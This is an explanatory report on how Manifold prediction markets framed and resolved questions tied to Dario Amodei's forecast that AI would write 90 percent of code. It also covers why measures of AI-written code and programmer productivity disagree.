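# Manifold markets on Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

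## What did Amodei predict, and how does Manifold turn a forecast into a market?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a cofounder of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. On 10 March 2025, at an event of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he forecast that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Users of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, turn such forecasts into questions that someone must eventually settle as YES or NO. Settling this one requires judgment, because Amodei did not say which code he meant or how to count it.

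### The remark

Amodei made the forecast while answering a question about jobs. Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, had asked where he stood between a future in which everyone can do "some really cool things" and one in which everyone is "sitting on their sofa collecting UBI" (universal basic income). The Council's uncorrected transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, records that he expected a complicated mix and was worried about work. He started from comparative advantage, the idea that people can keep useful work alongside a rival who is better at nearly everything, as long as they do what they are relatively best at. Using programming as his example, he said that "we are not far from the world" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code," and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." In twelve months, he said, "we may be in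 a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it.

Amodei then said that programmers would still have to specify what conditions the software must meet, decide on the overall design, fit the work to code that others had written, and judge whether the result was secure. While such "small pieces" remained, human productivity would go up. Later, AI would take over "all those little islands" too, in every industry. The 90 percent figure thus described a stage at which programmers still had plenty to do, so it can't be tested by counting programmers. Amodei has complained that people confuse the forecast with one about programmers' jobs. Talking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026, in *Dario Amodei*, he restated his forecast as 90 percent of the "lines of code" and called this "a very weak criterion".

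Amodei's three-to-six-month window for AI writing 90 percent of code, counted from the day of the event, ran from 10 June to 10 September 2025. He qualified that claim only with "I think". He also said that AI "may be" writing essentially all code within twelve months, which means by 10 March 2026. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post that the AI safety research group Redwood Research wrote a little over seven months after the event, tried to put numbers on the 90 percent claim. If Amodei's median was about four and a half months, or late July 2025, he was giving roughly a 65 percent chance of reaching 90 percent by the six-month mark. These numbers are Redwood's guess at what Amodei meant in conversation. The twelve-month claim is harder to test, because saying that something may happen isn't wrong if it doesn't. Amodei did state a confidence of "70 or 80 percent"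 that evening, but it applied to a much bigger forecast than the ones about code, that within two to four years models would match Nobel laureates across many fields and do any job a person can do remotely.

Within the week, some press reports had dropped Amodei's "may". Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, quoted him correctly in the body of a Fortune article, but the photo caption said without a hedge that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year. A day later Shibu (2025), in *‘I Do Have a Fair Amount of Concern.’*, wrote in Entrepreneur that AI would write "every line of code within the next year", then quoted the hedged original in the next paragraph. Business Insider's opening sentence, which Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) reproduces, kept a "could" but dropped "essentially". By September an article in Futurism, quoted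 in The Glittering Eye's *Why Was He Wrong?*, had also changed the dates, giving 90 percent in six months as Amodei's worst case and "essentially all" as possible in three. A market based on one of these versions would test a stronger claim than Amodei made.

Fore also added the word "all", paraphrasing the forecast as "90% of all the code produced" where Amodei had said "the code". The Information likewise wrote "90% of all code" when it looked back on the forecast after the six months were up. Amodei had left open whether he meant all code.

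### Which code, and who wrote it

Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code, but he didn't say how to calculate that share. "Is writing" suggests he meant new code rather than code already in use. The total could still be all new code, the code written by professional software engineers, or the code produced by one company.

The unit is also unspecified. Lines are the natural choice, and Amodei later adopted them, but one could count only merged code (code that a project has accepted into its main codebase), finished tasks, or the value of the software. The choice matters because AI makes it easy to produce many lines. Daring Fireball described a scenario in which people write about as many lines as they did a year earlier while AI generates ten times as many, much of it for apps and services that nobody would otherwise have built. AI's share would then be 10/11, or about 91 percent,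 even though people were writing about as much code as before.

The word "writing" is also ambiguous. A programmer may accept a line that an AI suggests and change half of it, or describe a function in English and have the AI produce all of it. Somebody has to decide which of these counts as the AI's work. As an extreme case, Patel suggested to Amodei that compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, in one sense already write all the lines of software.

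Much of the later argument has been about whose code Amodei meant. Under the all-code reading, he meant code written everywhere. He put no limit on "the code" and did not mention Anthropic's engineers. Froman had asked about everybody's jobs, and Amodei's answer ends with every industry. He also used "we" to mean society at large in "We are not far from the world", "we'll be there" and "we may be in a world", since it would be odd to describe Anthropic alone as approaching a world.

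The Anthropic-only reading relies on the phrase "what we are finding", which sounds like a company reporting its own observations. In March 2025, Anthropic could most closely observe its own staff using its own models. The short horizon also fits this reading. For AI to write 90 percent of the code at banks and government agencies by September, those institutions would have had to approve, buy and learn the tools in a single summer, whereas an AI lab can give its engineers a new model at once. Redwood Research judged the forecast on this reading, which it called the charitable one. In the same post, it acknowledged that one could reasonably take Amodei to mean all professional software engineering, in which case the forecast looks "substantially worse".

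Those four words may be weak evidence for the Anthropic-only reading, though. "What we are finding" often means no more than "what we are learning", and Anthropic also had evidence from outside the company. Later in the same conversation, Amodei described the Anthropic Economic Index, which summarises what people use Claude for. Even a finding about Anthropic's staff could be his grounds for a forecast about everyone. When Amodei defended the forecast in October 2025, he said it was true "within Anthropic and within a number of companies that we work with", which is wider than the Anthropic-only reading and far narrower than the all-code one.

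Amodei's wording fits a forecast about all code better than one about Anthropic's code alone, but the narrower reading probably better describes what he was seeing when he spoke.

Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, seems to have understood the forecast as the broad claim. He disagreed with it the next day at the SXSW festival, where, as Fore reported, he expected the number to be "more like 20-30% of the code". He reasoned, according to Slashdot's *IBM CEO Doesn't Think AI Will Replace Programmers Anytime Soon*, that AI handles some simple uses well, but that in an equally large number of complicated ones its contribution is "going to be zero". The average across both kinds would have to be well below 90 percent. Krishna named no date in the remarks quoted, so his estimate is harder to score than Amodei's. It was also modest, since Fore's article cites Google's chief executive, Sundar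 Pichai, for the claim that AI was already producing more than 25 percent of that company's new code.

Krishna and Amodei were closer on the near future of programmers than their percentages suggest. Krishna expected that a company whose programmers became more productive would win market share and so want more code. Amodei also expected productivity to rise at first, but he did not expect that phase to last.

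### From a forecast to a bet

A prediction market lets people trade shares whose payout depends on a future event. Kalshi and Polymarket, which The Information describes as the two biggest, take real money. Manifold uses a play currency called mana, written Ṁ. According to Manifold's FAQ, every user starts with Ṁ1,000 for free and can buy more, but cannot convert any of it to cash. Traders compete for standing on the site.

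In a yes/no market, each YES share pays Ṁ1 if the market settles as YES and nothing if it settles as NO. NO shares do the reverse. The price of a YES share therefore stays between Ṁ0 and Ṁ1, and people read it as a probability. A trader who thinks an event is 40 percent likely has reason to buy YES at any price below Ṁ0.40, which pushes the price up towards that trader's estimate.

Suppose a market asks whether AI will write 90 percent of code by some date, and YES stands at 25 percent. One trader spends Ṁ100 on YES with a limit order, which is an order to buy only at a stated price. At Ṁ0.25 each, Ṁ100 buys 400 shares. Another trader takes the opposite side and pays Ṁ0.75 each for 400 NO shares, or Ṁ300. Between them they have put in Ṁ400, and the way the market settles (its resolution) determines who gets it:

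| Resolution | YES trader, who paid Ṁ100, receives | NO trader, who paid Ṁ300, receives |
|---|---|---|
| YES | Ṁ400 | Ṁ0 |
| NO | Ṁ0 | Ṁ400 |
| 50% | Ṁ200 | Ṁ200 |
| N/A (cancelled) | Ṁ100 | Ṁ300 |

If the YES trader is right that the true chance is 40 percent, the bet is worth 0.40 × Ṁ400 = Ṁ160 on average, an expected profit of Ṁ60. Without the limit, the order could push the price up as it filled, and Ṁ100 would then buy fewer than 400 shares. The 50% row means that the creator judged the outcome to lie halfway between YES and NO, not that AI wrote half the code. Manifold recommends settling yes/no markets fully to YES or NO unless the creator has a good reason to do otherwise.

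Whoever wrote the question normally makes that judgement. Any user can create a market, set its resolution criteria (the written conditions for YES and NO), and later rule on whether they were met. The site's founders chose this deliberately. *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold* argues that requiring objective criteria limits people to narrow questions that are easy to judge, rather than the ones they want answered. Manifold would rather let somebody ask "Will I enjoy moving to Miami" and trust that person to answer honestly. A price of 25 percent is therefore the traders' estimate of the chance that a market's creator will rule YES under that market's criteria. Because Amodei's forecast is loosely worded, they are betting on the creator's interpretation of "the code" as well as on the state of programming.

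Creators can also add to the criteria while people are trading. In *Guidance for running a market*, Manifold expects them to do so when the original wording is too vague or later events make it outdated, and not to exploit technicalities in their own markets. A clarification can move the price as much as any news. If someone buys YES assuming that Anthropic's own code would be enough, and the creator then announces that the question covers code written worldwide, those shares lose most of their value.

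Trading stops on the closing date, but the market stays unsettled until its creator rules on the outcome, and the creator may extend the date if the answer is still unclear. If the creator has disappeared, Manifold's rules let volunteer moderators settle an ambiguous market when three out of three agree on one interpretation, and cancel it when they do not. Moderators correct an active creator only for a blatant error, one that everybody agrees is wrong under the criteria. They leave a ruling in place if it is "defensible, even if poorly". Two creators could therefore copy the same sentence of Amodei's into two markets, interpret it differently, and settle one YES and the other NO, and moderators would probably let both rulings stand if someone complained.

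Creators can no longer cancel a market themselves if they find the question unanswerable. An older copy of the site's documentation, *Market details*, let creators resolve their own markets N/A, which returns everyone's stake and reverses any profit traders made by selling early. The current FAQ reserves N/A for moderators and staff, and warns people not to create markets expecting that outcome. A creator who concludes after the deadline that nobody can measure the AI share of code must therefore choose YES, NO or a percentage, delay the decision, or persuade a moderator to cancel the market.

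## How did Manifold's markets define the AI share of code, and how were they settled?

There is no known Manifold market on either part of Amodei's forecast, that AI would write 90 percent of code by September 2025 and that it could write "essentially all" of it by March 2026. The closest is a market on whether a major tech company other than Anthropic would report that AI generated at least 98 percent of its code. Trading closed with the price at 4 percent, and the market was still unresolved in June 2026. Other users created markets on what coding agents (AI systems that write, run and edit code over many steps) could do. Two of those were resolved, one YES in July 2025 and the other NO in January 2026, and traders disputed both rulings.

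### The 98 percent market

Richard Branman, who trades as RichBran, asked whether such a report would appear before 1 April 2026. Accrue, a website that tracks prediction markets, listed the question in June 2026 with 59 traders and a last price of 4 percent. Accrue showed none of his five markets as resolved, though it does mark other creators' markets that way, so he probably hadn't ruled on the question yet. His question about whether an AI model would reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was also closed but unresolved, nearly a year after the contest.

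Branman's title doesn't mention Amodei, but the threshold and date suggest a connection. 98 percent is a reasonable reading of "essentially all", and 1 April came three weeks after Amodei's twelve months ran out. The exception for Anthropic, which Amodei runs, also suggests that Branman had the forecast in mind. He could have got the idea elsewhere, though, since he took another of his coding questions from *AI 2027*, a scenario for the near future of AI by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project.

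If Branman meant to test Amodei's forecast, he changed it considerably by asking what share of code a company would report AI was writing, rather than what share AI would actually write. This makes the market much easier to settle, because Branman only has to find a public statement with a high enough number, not estimate the share himself. Traders on both sides can read the same statement.

The share a company reports can differ from the share AI actually wrote. The market would resolve NO if AI wrote 99 percent of a company's code but the company never published the figure. It would resolve YES if another company announced 98 percent after counting every line its engineers had accepted from an AI, however much they rewrote afterwards. Executives have reasons to announce high numbers, and 404 Media describes them as loving to brag about this figure.

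Excluding Anthropic removes a company with an obvious interest in the answer, but also the one with the strongest claim. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, put the AI share across the company at "pretty much 100%". If Branman had counted Anthropic, he would have had a good case for YES. The strongest remaining evidence came from an OpenAI researcher, also quoted by Fortune, who gave a figure of 100% but only for the researcher's own code. To accept it, Branman would have had to treat one employee's remark as a company report. Google was well below the threshold, with AI writing three quarters of its new code in April 2026.

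A price of 4 percent fits that record. Anyone who knew of an announcement that plainly met the title could have bought YES at Ṁ0.04 and expected Ṁ1 back, so the low price is some evidence that there was no such announcement. It is very weak evidence about Amodei's forecast of 90 percent, because every major tech company could have reported 95 percent without any reaching Branman's threshold.

### A forecast about Amazon's programmers

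Manifold users had tried to pin down a loosely worded coding forecast before. In a recording leaked in 2024, Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon's cloud business AWS, said that in 24 months "most developers might not be coding". One user created a market with almost the same wording, *Could most developers stop coding in 24 months?* Commenters asked what "most" and "could" meant, and one called the prediction "a textbook case of using vague words". The creator then proposed that "most" would mean more than half of the people who wrote code for a living at the time, and "could" would mean that they'd do their jobs better if they stopped writing code completely. Somebody could in principle count the developers, but applying the definition of "could" requires knowing how well they would work if they stopped coding.

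Another user, coproduct, wrote a version with, in their words, "a more objective resolution criterion". The market, *Will 50% or more of AWS developers stop coding for AWS*, would resolve YES if a credible source stated that, within two years, AWS had laid off at least half of the developers it employed in early September 2024 or moved them to jobs outside software engineering, and NO otherwise. This is far easier to judge, but it differs from Garman's claim, which was about developers no longer writing code. An engineer who spends the day instructing coding agents and checking their output would fit his claim but count towards NO, because they still have an engineering job.

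Under these criteria, as under Branman's, the market would resolve NO if no credible source published a percentage, even if AWS had moved half its developers to other work.

The price hardly moved, although coding agents improved greatly over the same period. It was 11 percent in February 2025 and 10 percent a year later, and Accrue still gave it as 10 percent in June 2026, three months before the two years were up. Traders were probably pricing the chance of mass layoffs and transfers at one company, which better AI would not necessarily cause.

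A "credible source" rule would also have caused a problem in a market on Amodei's forecast, because a creator who waited could have found respectable sources for either answer. When the six months were up, Palazzolo and Drew, in *Why Anthropic’s Coding Prediction Hasn’t Panned Out*, judged that his forecast had not come true. In March 2026, Daring Fireball wrote that AI might well be generating 90 percent or more of the lines written that day. Both could be right, since they concern different dates. But a creator who waited until the following spring to rule on the September deadline might easily have counted the forecast as correct even if it had come true only after the deadline.

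### Setting the AI a task

Some creators asked whether an AI could do a particular kind of work instead of relying on statistics. James Grugett, who used to work at Manifold, did this in *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us*, which gave the agents a year. Grugett would describe a change in a paragraph or so, and the agent would have to produce a pull request, a proposed change that a programmer reviews before merging it into the main code. He would leave only a few comments, and the whole process had to take under 30 minutes and work "fairly reliably". When he wrote the question, he had just tried this with an existing tool, and it had failed.

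By February 2025 the price of YES was 80 percent. As the deadline approached, traders began to argue about who should run the test. A user called ian, who worked on Manifold's code, offered to do it but was also the largest holder of YES shares. CalibratedNeutral, who had a lot of mana at stake, asked for Grugett or a third party instead, and ian agreed.

In one informal trial, a colleague of ian's got an agent to write a feature with two prompts, in what ian thought was less than ten minutes, but the code still contained an error that needed another prompt. CalibratedNeutral pointed out that more than 30 minutes had passed since ian's first comment, which made the trial a failure. The time limit was meant to test the agent, but the delay came from the people supervising it: "[O]h we stopped paying attention," ian replied.

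Grugett ran the deciding test himself in July 2025. He chose Claude Code, as the best agent apart from his own startup's, and asked it to build a new agent template for the startup's product. It succeeded, and he resolved the market YES. A trader, VitorBosshard, objected that a template sounded more like a snippet than a feature. Grugett agreed that the answer "isn't obviously YES" and said one could make a case for either side. He then pointed to a better example, in which an agent had changed nine files and about 200 lines of Manifold's code so that moderators could delete spam comments. VitorBosshard accepted that several examples in the discussion were real features.

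Those examples, which cover months of use by several developers, support the ruling better than the final test does, because one success cannot show that an agent works "fairly reliably".

The user vluzko set a harder task in Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* An AI would have to take instructions in ordinary language and do all the routine work of a programmer just out of university, including editing code, writing tests and going "back and forth with managers" about what they wanted. vluzko did not originally specify how well the AI had to do this work. When traders asked, vluzko answered that it would have to be as good as an entry-level coder, and that the most straightforward way for the market to resolve YES would be for tech companies to start using AI for such work.

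In March 2025 vluzko added that existing AIs could not already replace entry-level coders. Manifold appends AI-written summaries of creators' comments to the criteria, and that month's summary turned this observation into a rule excluding "current generation models available at the time of resolution". Read literally, the rule made YES impossible, since any AI that passed the test would have to be available then. Nobody seems to have relied on the rule in the argument that followed.

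On 6 January 2026 vluzko resolved the market NO. vluzko wrote that the question felt "incredibly close", but that it still wasn't useful to give Claude Code a junior developer's workload and then just review what came back. A trader, AdamK, replied that the market was "misresolved". AdamK argued that the criteria described a routine that an AI had to complete, and did not require vluzko to find the result useful. AdamK had also asked AI research tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their answers all favoured YES, though Google's wavered. vluzko answered that traders had had almost four years to ask for clarification.

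Another user, IsaacKing, reported spending over $200 trying to get Claude to complete a software project that any junior developer worth hiring could do easily. AdamK asked what share of the computer science graduates who found programming jobs in 2019 could have finished it in under 80 hours with as little feedback as Claude had received, and thought 80 percent was a very generous upper limit. Their disagreement was at least as much about the ability of ordinary new graduates as about Claude's. The NO ruling was defensible because vluzko had said years earlier that the AI must match an entry-level coder. But vluzko justified the ruling with a personal test that was not in the criteria, and AdamK was right to object to that.

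Grugett resolved a market YES in July 2025 based on what Claude Code could do. Six months later, vluzko resolved another market NO, even though a newer version of Claude Code with a stronger model was available, because that market required AI to work like a junior colleague and Grugett's required only that it build small features.

Creators can reduce such disputes by listing borderline cases in advance. For a Manifold question about whether an AI will be able to write a program of roughly 10,000 lines in 2029, the creator said he would accept an agent that could build a website or a data structure library, even if it could not write highly secure code or an efficient compiler. Branman clarified his criteria later for *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans*, a Manifold question based on the *AI 2027* scenario. He first wrote that YES required AI to be able to do every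 economically valuable coding task that a person could do. About nine days after the scenario came out, he clarified that an AI would have to replace any human developer in all their technical work, apart from AI research. One trader thought this was the right decision but "different from what your resolution criteria implied".

None of these tests measures the AI share of code. An agent that can reliably write small features will write little of the world's code if few programmers use it. AI could also write most of the lines in a project and still fail vluzko's test if a person kept breaking the work into pieces and correcting the results. One of Grugett's traders raised the problem of authorship by asking whether a feature would count if the trader had to rewrite most of the code.

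### Taking 90 percent for granted

In February 2026 one user treated the matter as more or less settled. Manifold's *When will automated driving be as good as automated coding is now* (2026) assumes that AI writes the "majority (~90%?)" of code, and for context refers traders to Amodei's interview with Patel, which includes his own account of the forecast. Further down, an AI-written passage puts the figure at 70 to 90 percent for Anthropic and attributes 4 percent of public commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub to Claude Code. These numbers don't conflict, since they cover different bodies of code and the second counts only one tool, but neither supports 90 percent for code in general.

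Two traders disagreed with the creator's assessment of AI coding. One thought it was "pretty good" but not good enough to be generating 90 percent of all code. The other was "trusting that you will stick by the quality described in the description". If traders follow the description, which is the sensible way to trade on such a question, the prices for each year reflect when they expect cars to reach the standard the creator described, whether or not they believe that coding had reached it. The market had only four traders, so its prices are weak evidence even of that.

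### What a price would have meant

Suppose somebody had opened a market on whether AI was writing 90 percent of the code by September 2025, without saying whose code. A trader thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the creator will adopt the all-code reading, on which the forecast is only 2 percent likely to be true. The trader gives the other 30 percent to the Anthropic-only reading, on which it is 40 percent likely to be true. The fair price of YES is the chance of a YES ruling, added up over both readings:

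0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.014 + 0.12 = 0.134, or 13.4 percent.

These probabilities are made up, and Redwood Research doubted that the forecast had come true even at Anthropic. But the example shows how misleading the price could be. The trader doesn't put the chance at 13.4 percent under either reading, and nearly nine tenths of the price (0.12 out of 0.134) comes from the reading the trader considers less likely. If the creator clarified the question, the fair price would move to 40 percent (only Anthropic's code) or 2 percent (all code).

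A second trader might agree with the first about all the facts but give the Anthropic-only reading a 70 percent chance. That trader's fair price would be 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 28.6 percent. The two would bet against each other at 20 percent even though they agreed about how much code AI was writing. A third trader, certain of the all-code reading and much more optimistic about AI, could also arrive at 13.4 percent. Nobody could tell from the price alone which of these beliefs produced it.

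The calculation also assumes that the creator's choice of reading doesn't depend on how the evidence turns out. If the creator is more likely to choose the Anthropic-only reading when the forecast looks true under that reading, the chance of a YES resolution is higher than 13.4 percent.

Better criteria reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. The 4 percent on Branman's market could mean that traders saw a 4 percent chance of an unmistakable company report. It could also mean that they saw a 20 percent chance of an arguable statement, such as the OpenAI researcher's, and a 20 percent chance that Branman would accept it. Professional judges also face this difficulty. At the real-money exchange Kalshi, a staff member decides whether an event meets the criteria. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that with thousands of markets resolving every month, some rulings will inevitably involve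 edge cases. It gives the example of a market on whether something has "prevented" Iran's Supreme Leader from fulfilling his duties, which might technically include being stuck in a lift for half an hour.

vluzko also defended the NO ruling by telling AdamK that there was no need to stop for discussion when the ruling and the market were "in strong agreement", because the market "already represents the consensus". But traders had been betting on how vluzko would rule, which weakens this defence. A low price could mean that they thought AI was worse than a new graduate, or only that they expected vluzko to think so.

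## Why do measures of AI-written code disagree?

Two people can look at the same month's work at the same company and correctly report AI shares of 60 percent and 91.5 percent. The share depends on which code they count, what unit they use, at what stage between first draft and finished product they measure, and how much of a line an AI must write for it to count as AI-written. Even if they agreed on all of that, they couldn't tell from the share how much labour AI had saved.

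### One month at an imaginary company

Suppose a company merges 100,000 lines of code in a month. Coding agents wrote 60,000 of them. Another 15,000 began as AI suggestions that programmers edited, and programmers typed the remaining 25,000. The company also produced 300,000 lines of throwaway scripts, such as a program that draws one chart and never runs again. AI wrote 97 percent of those, or 291,000 lines.

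| What the company counts | AI lines | All lines | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code, crediting AI only with agents' lines | 60,000 | 100,000 | 60% |
| Merged code, crediting AI with edited suggestions too | 75,000 | 100,000 | 75% |
| Merged code and scripts, crediting AI with edited suggestions too | 366,000 | 400,000 | 91.5% |

Only the last figure passes 90 percent, and three quarters of the lines behind it are scripts that nobody kept.

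Anthropic has published two figures that differ partly for this reason. *When AI builds itself* (2026) put Claude's share of merged code above 80 percent, and explained that the company's leaders had estimated 90 percent or more by including scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research preferred to count merged code because people don't usually have one-off scripts in mind when they talk about how much an engineer has written. That seems right for a forecast made in a conversation about jobs, since few companies would have paid someone to write most of those scripts. Counting only merged code works less well at an AI lab, where researchers may never merge the code for a valuable experiment.

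The company could also count lines earlier, when AI generates them or a programmer accepts them, or later, after programmers have deleted some. Swarmia's *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a guide for customers of its software analytics, warns that an engineer could accept 200 lines from Claude Code but open a pull request with only 10. Dividing accepted lines by merged lines would give that engineer an AI share of 2,000 percent.

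### Characters, commits and pull requests

Google's engineers have measured AI's share of code in characters instead of lines. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported that AI was completing 50 percent of characters. That figure is the number of AI-generated characters programmers accepted, divided by the sum of those characters and the ones programmers typed. Pasted characters were not counted.

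Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, calculated AI's share of code with and without pasted text in the total. Over four weeks in March 2025, the month of Amodei's forecast, the share was 70.6 percent without pasted text and 28.7 percent with it, even after they excluded very large pastes. These figures imply that of every 100 characters counted, about 29 came from accepted AI suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. Some of the pasted text may have come from a chatbot, but the formula doesn't count it as AI-written.

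A rule like this could explain a drop in Google's public figures. Four months after its engineers reported 50 percent, the company said that AI generated about a quarter of its code (Jacobs, *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*). It is more likely that Google counted differently than that its programmers halved their use of AI over one summer.

Larger units bring other distortions. Anthropic's dashboard for companies labels a pull request as AI-assisted if it contains at least one line written with Claude Code. A company could therefore report AI in every pull request while its staff typed 99 percent of the lines. Commit counts depend on how often each tool commits. According to Amplifying's *Methodology*, which describes an index of coding agents' public work, Google's agent Jules averages about 3.4 commits per pull request and GitHub's Copilot agent about 2, while Replit's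 agent saves a checkpoint after every prompt. The same feature could therefore add more to the AI total with one agent than with another.

### Deciding who wrote a line

The basic formula for AI's share of code can be simple. JetBrains' *AI activity and impact*, which documents the company's tools for programmers, divides committed AI-generated lines by all committed lines. Identifying the AI-generated lines is harder, because finished code contains no record of who typed it.

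One solution is to label code as it is written. According to *Details on AI Code Tracking API*, a thread on the company's forum, the AI code editor Cursor tags each new or changed line as autocomplete, AI chat output or manual typing, then adds up the tags when the programmer commits the code. But the labels are fragile. In another thread, *Dashboard AI Share of Committed Code metrics changed*, a customer asked why the dashboard now showed an AI share of about 40 percent for October 2025 when they remembered 18 percent. Cursor replied that it had refined the calculation, so if the customer remembered correctly, the reported share more than doubled with no change to the code. Cursor also said that automatic formatting can break the match between a line and its label, and that it has to analyse the commit on the machine where the AI wrote the code.

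For each merged pull request, Anthropic finds the Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after. It then compares the added lines with what Claude Code produced, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. It skips very short lines and files that other software generates. If a programmer has changed the AI's code by more than 20 percent, Anthropic doesn't count it as Claude Code's.

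That last rule would split the imaginary company's 15,000 edited lines. If programmers had heavily rewritten 5,000 of them and lightly edited the rest, the AI share of merged code would be 70 percent. Anthropic describes the dashboard's figures as deliberate underestimates. Its own figure of over 80 percent is probably low too, because its tracking has gaps and other automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines.

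Loose wording can leave unclear what counts as AI-written code. Anthropic's *Comprendere l'impatto di Claude Code con le metriche di contribuzione*, a post introducing the dashboard, says that 70 to 90 percent of the company's code is written "with Claude Code assistance". That could include code for which a person did most of the work.

Outsiders have much less evidence. They can search public code on GitHub for the marks that some agents leave, but Amplifying can't detect any for 12 of the 34 agents it tracks. It also can't see private projects, and programmers who combine several commits into one before merging erase the agent's mark. Amplifying therefore treats every count as a minimum. The 4 percent of public GitHub commits attributed to Claude Code is also best read as a minimum.

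### From one company to the world

Under the all-code reading of the forecast, one company's success hardly matters. Suppose a company that writes 1 percent of the world's code reaches an AI share of 90 percent while everyone else is at 30 percent. The world figure is

0.01 × 90 + 0.99 × 30 = 30.6 percent.

The same applies to a company with a few enthusiastic teams.

These weights change as people adopt AI, because those who use it most also produce more code. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the company in the example multiplied its output by eight and nobody else changed anything, it would write 8/107 of the world's code, or about 7.5 percent, and the world AI share would rise from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. An average that gave every programmer equal weight would stay at 30.6 percent.

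### Whether lines are worth counting

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on the forum LessWrong, scored Amodei's 90 percent forecast as "False in the relevant sense" when the six months ended, and rejected line count as a relevant metric. A commenter replied that lines are a bad measure of productivity but a fairly natural measure of how much code there is, and probably what Amodei meant. Taylor answered that anyone could write a script that generates enormous numbers of lines, and that code merged at particular big tech companies would be a much better test. The commenter agreed that the forecast needed some such limit and suggested "economically useful code", since Amodei had been discussing jobs.

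Taylor's example is an objection to counting all code, since one can exclude the junk and still count the remaining lines. The commenter has the better case about what Amodei meant, because Amodei later spoke of lines. This settles how to score the forecast, but it doesn't show that reaching 90 percent would matter much.

John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, had put the forecast in his calendar for March 2026, expecting to laugh at it. When the date came, he concluded, without citing any measurement, that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile", because the forecast suggested that AI would only replace lines people would otherwise have written, not also add new software. People might go on writing code, or reviewing it line by line, while their share of the total became very small.

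A month earlier, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel had been less impressed by the new software. People told him they were starting many projects, but he saw no "renaissance of software" in the world. The amount of code was growing, and according to Anthropic, GitHub was receiving 275 million commits a week by mid-2026, compared with about a billion in all of 2025. But commit counts don't measure how many people found the results useful.

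Amodei agreed with Patel that lines of code and productivity were different things, and laid out a series of milestones. First AI writes 90 percent of the code, then all of it. Next it does 90 percent of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up computing environments, testing features and writing memos, and then all the tasks they do today. A 90 percent fall in demand for software engineers comes later still. Amodei thought engineers could still have work after AI took over all their present tasks, because they could move up to managing it.

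### Why a share of code isn't a measure of speed

Suppose programmers spend 30 percent of their time writing code and the rest on design, testing, review and meetings. If AI wrote 90 percent of their lines instantly, and nobody had to check them, programmers would save 27 percent of their time. They could then do about 1.37 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.73). If AI wrote every line, they could do only about 1.43 times as much.

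The 30 percent figure is invented, but any job has parts that faster typing doesn't help. Anthropic found that as AI produced more code, human review became a bottleneck. The example also seems to contradict Amodei, who described the step from 90 to 100 percent of code as "a big difference in productivity". He could still be right if the last tenth of the lines takes far more than a tenth of the time, or if having AI write those lines too means a person no longer has to stay involved.

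Programmers can use AI to write code without working faster. The clearest evidence is a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years completed 246 real tasks. A random draw with even odds decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer on the tasks where they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

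Yet when the programmers could use AI, they wrote 47 percent more lines of code relative to how long they had expected the tasks to take. Anyone counting only lines would have concluded that AI helped a great deal. Becker and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra code contributed to the slowdown. They had chosen to measure time because AI can make code wordier without making it do more, and programmers can split one job into several pull requests. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and all of them said they had to modify AI-written code.

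The trial covered experts working on large projects they knew well, using the tools of early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from it. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers now took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, though both results were also compatible with no effect.

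The true gain was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some from joining. Other participants did unrelated work while an agent was running, which made their reported hours for a task hard to interpret. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that newer models sped programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial could no longer reliably measure by how much.

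METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. METR had expected a gap, because people use AI for jobs that they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in minutes that would have taken days by hand. The dashboard would raise the AI share of code but add little to the project.

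Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew how badly programmers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident both had overstated the gain.

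## What share of code was AI writing at the deadlines, and what is it now?

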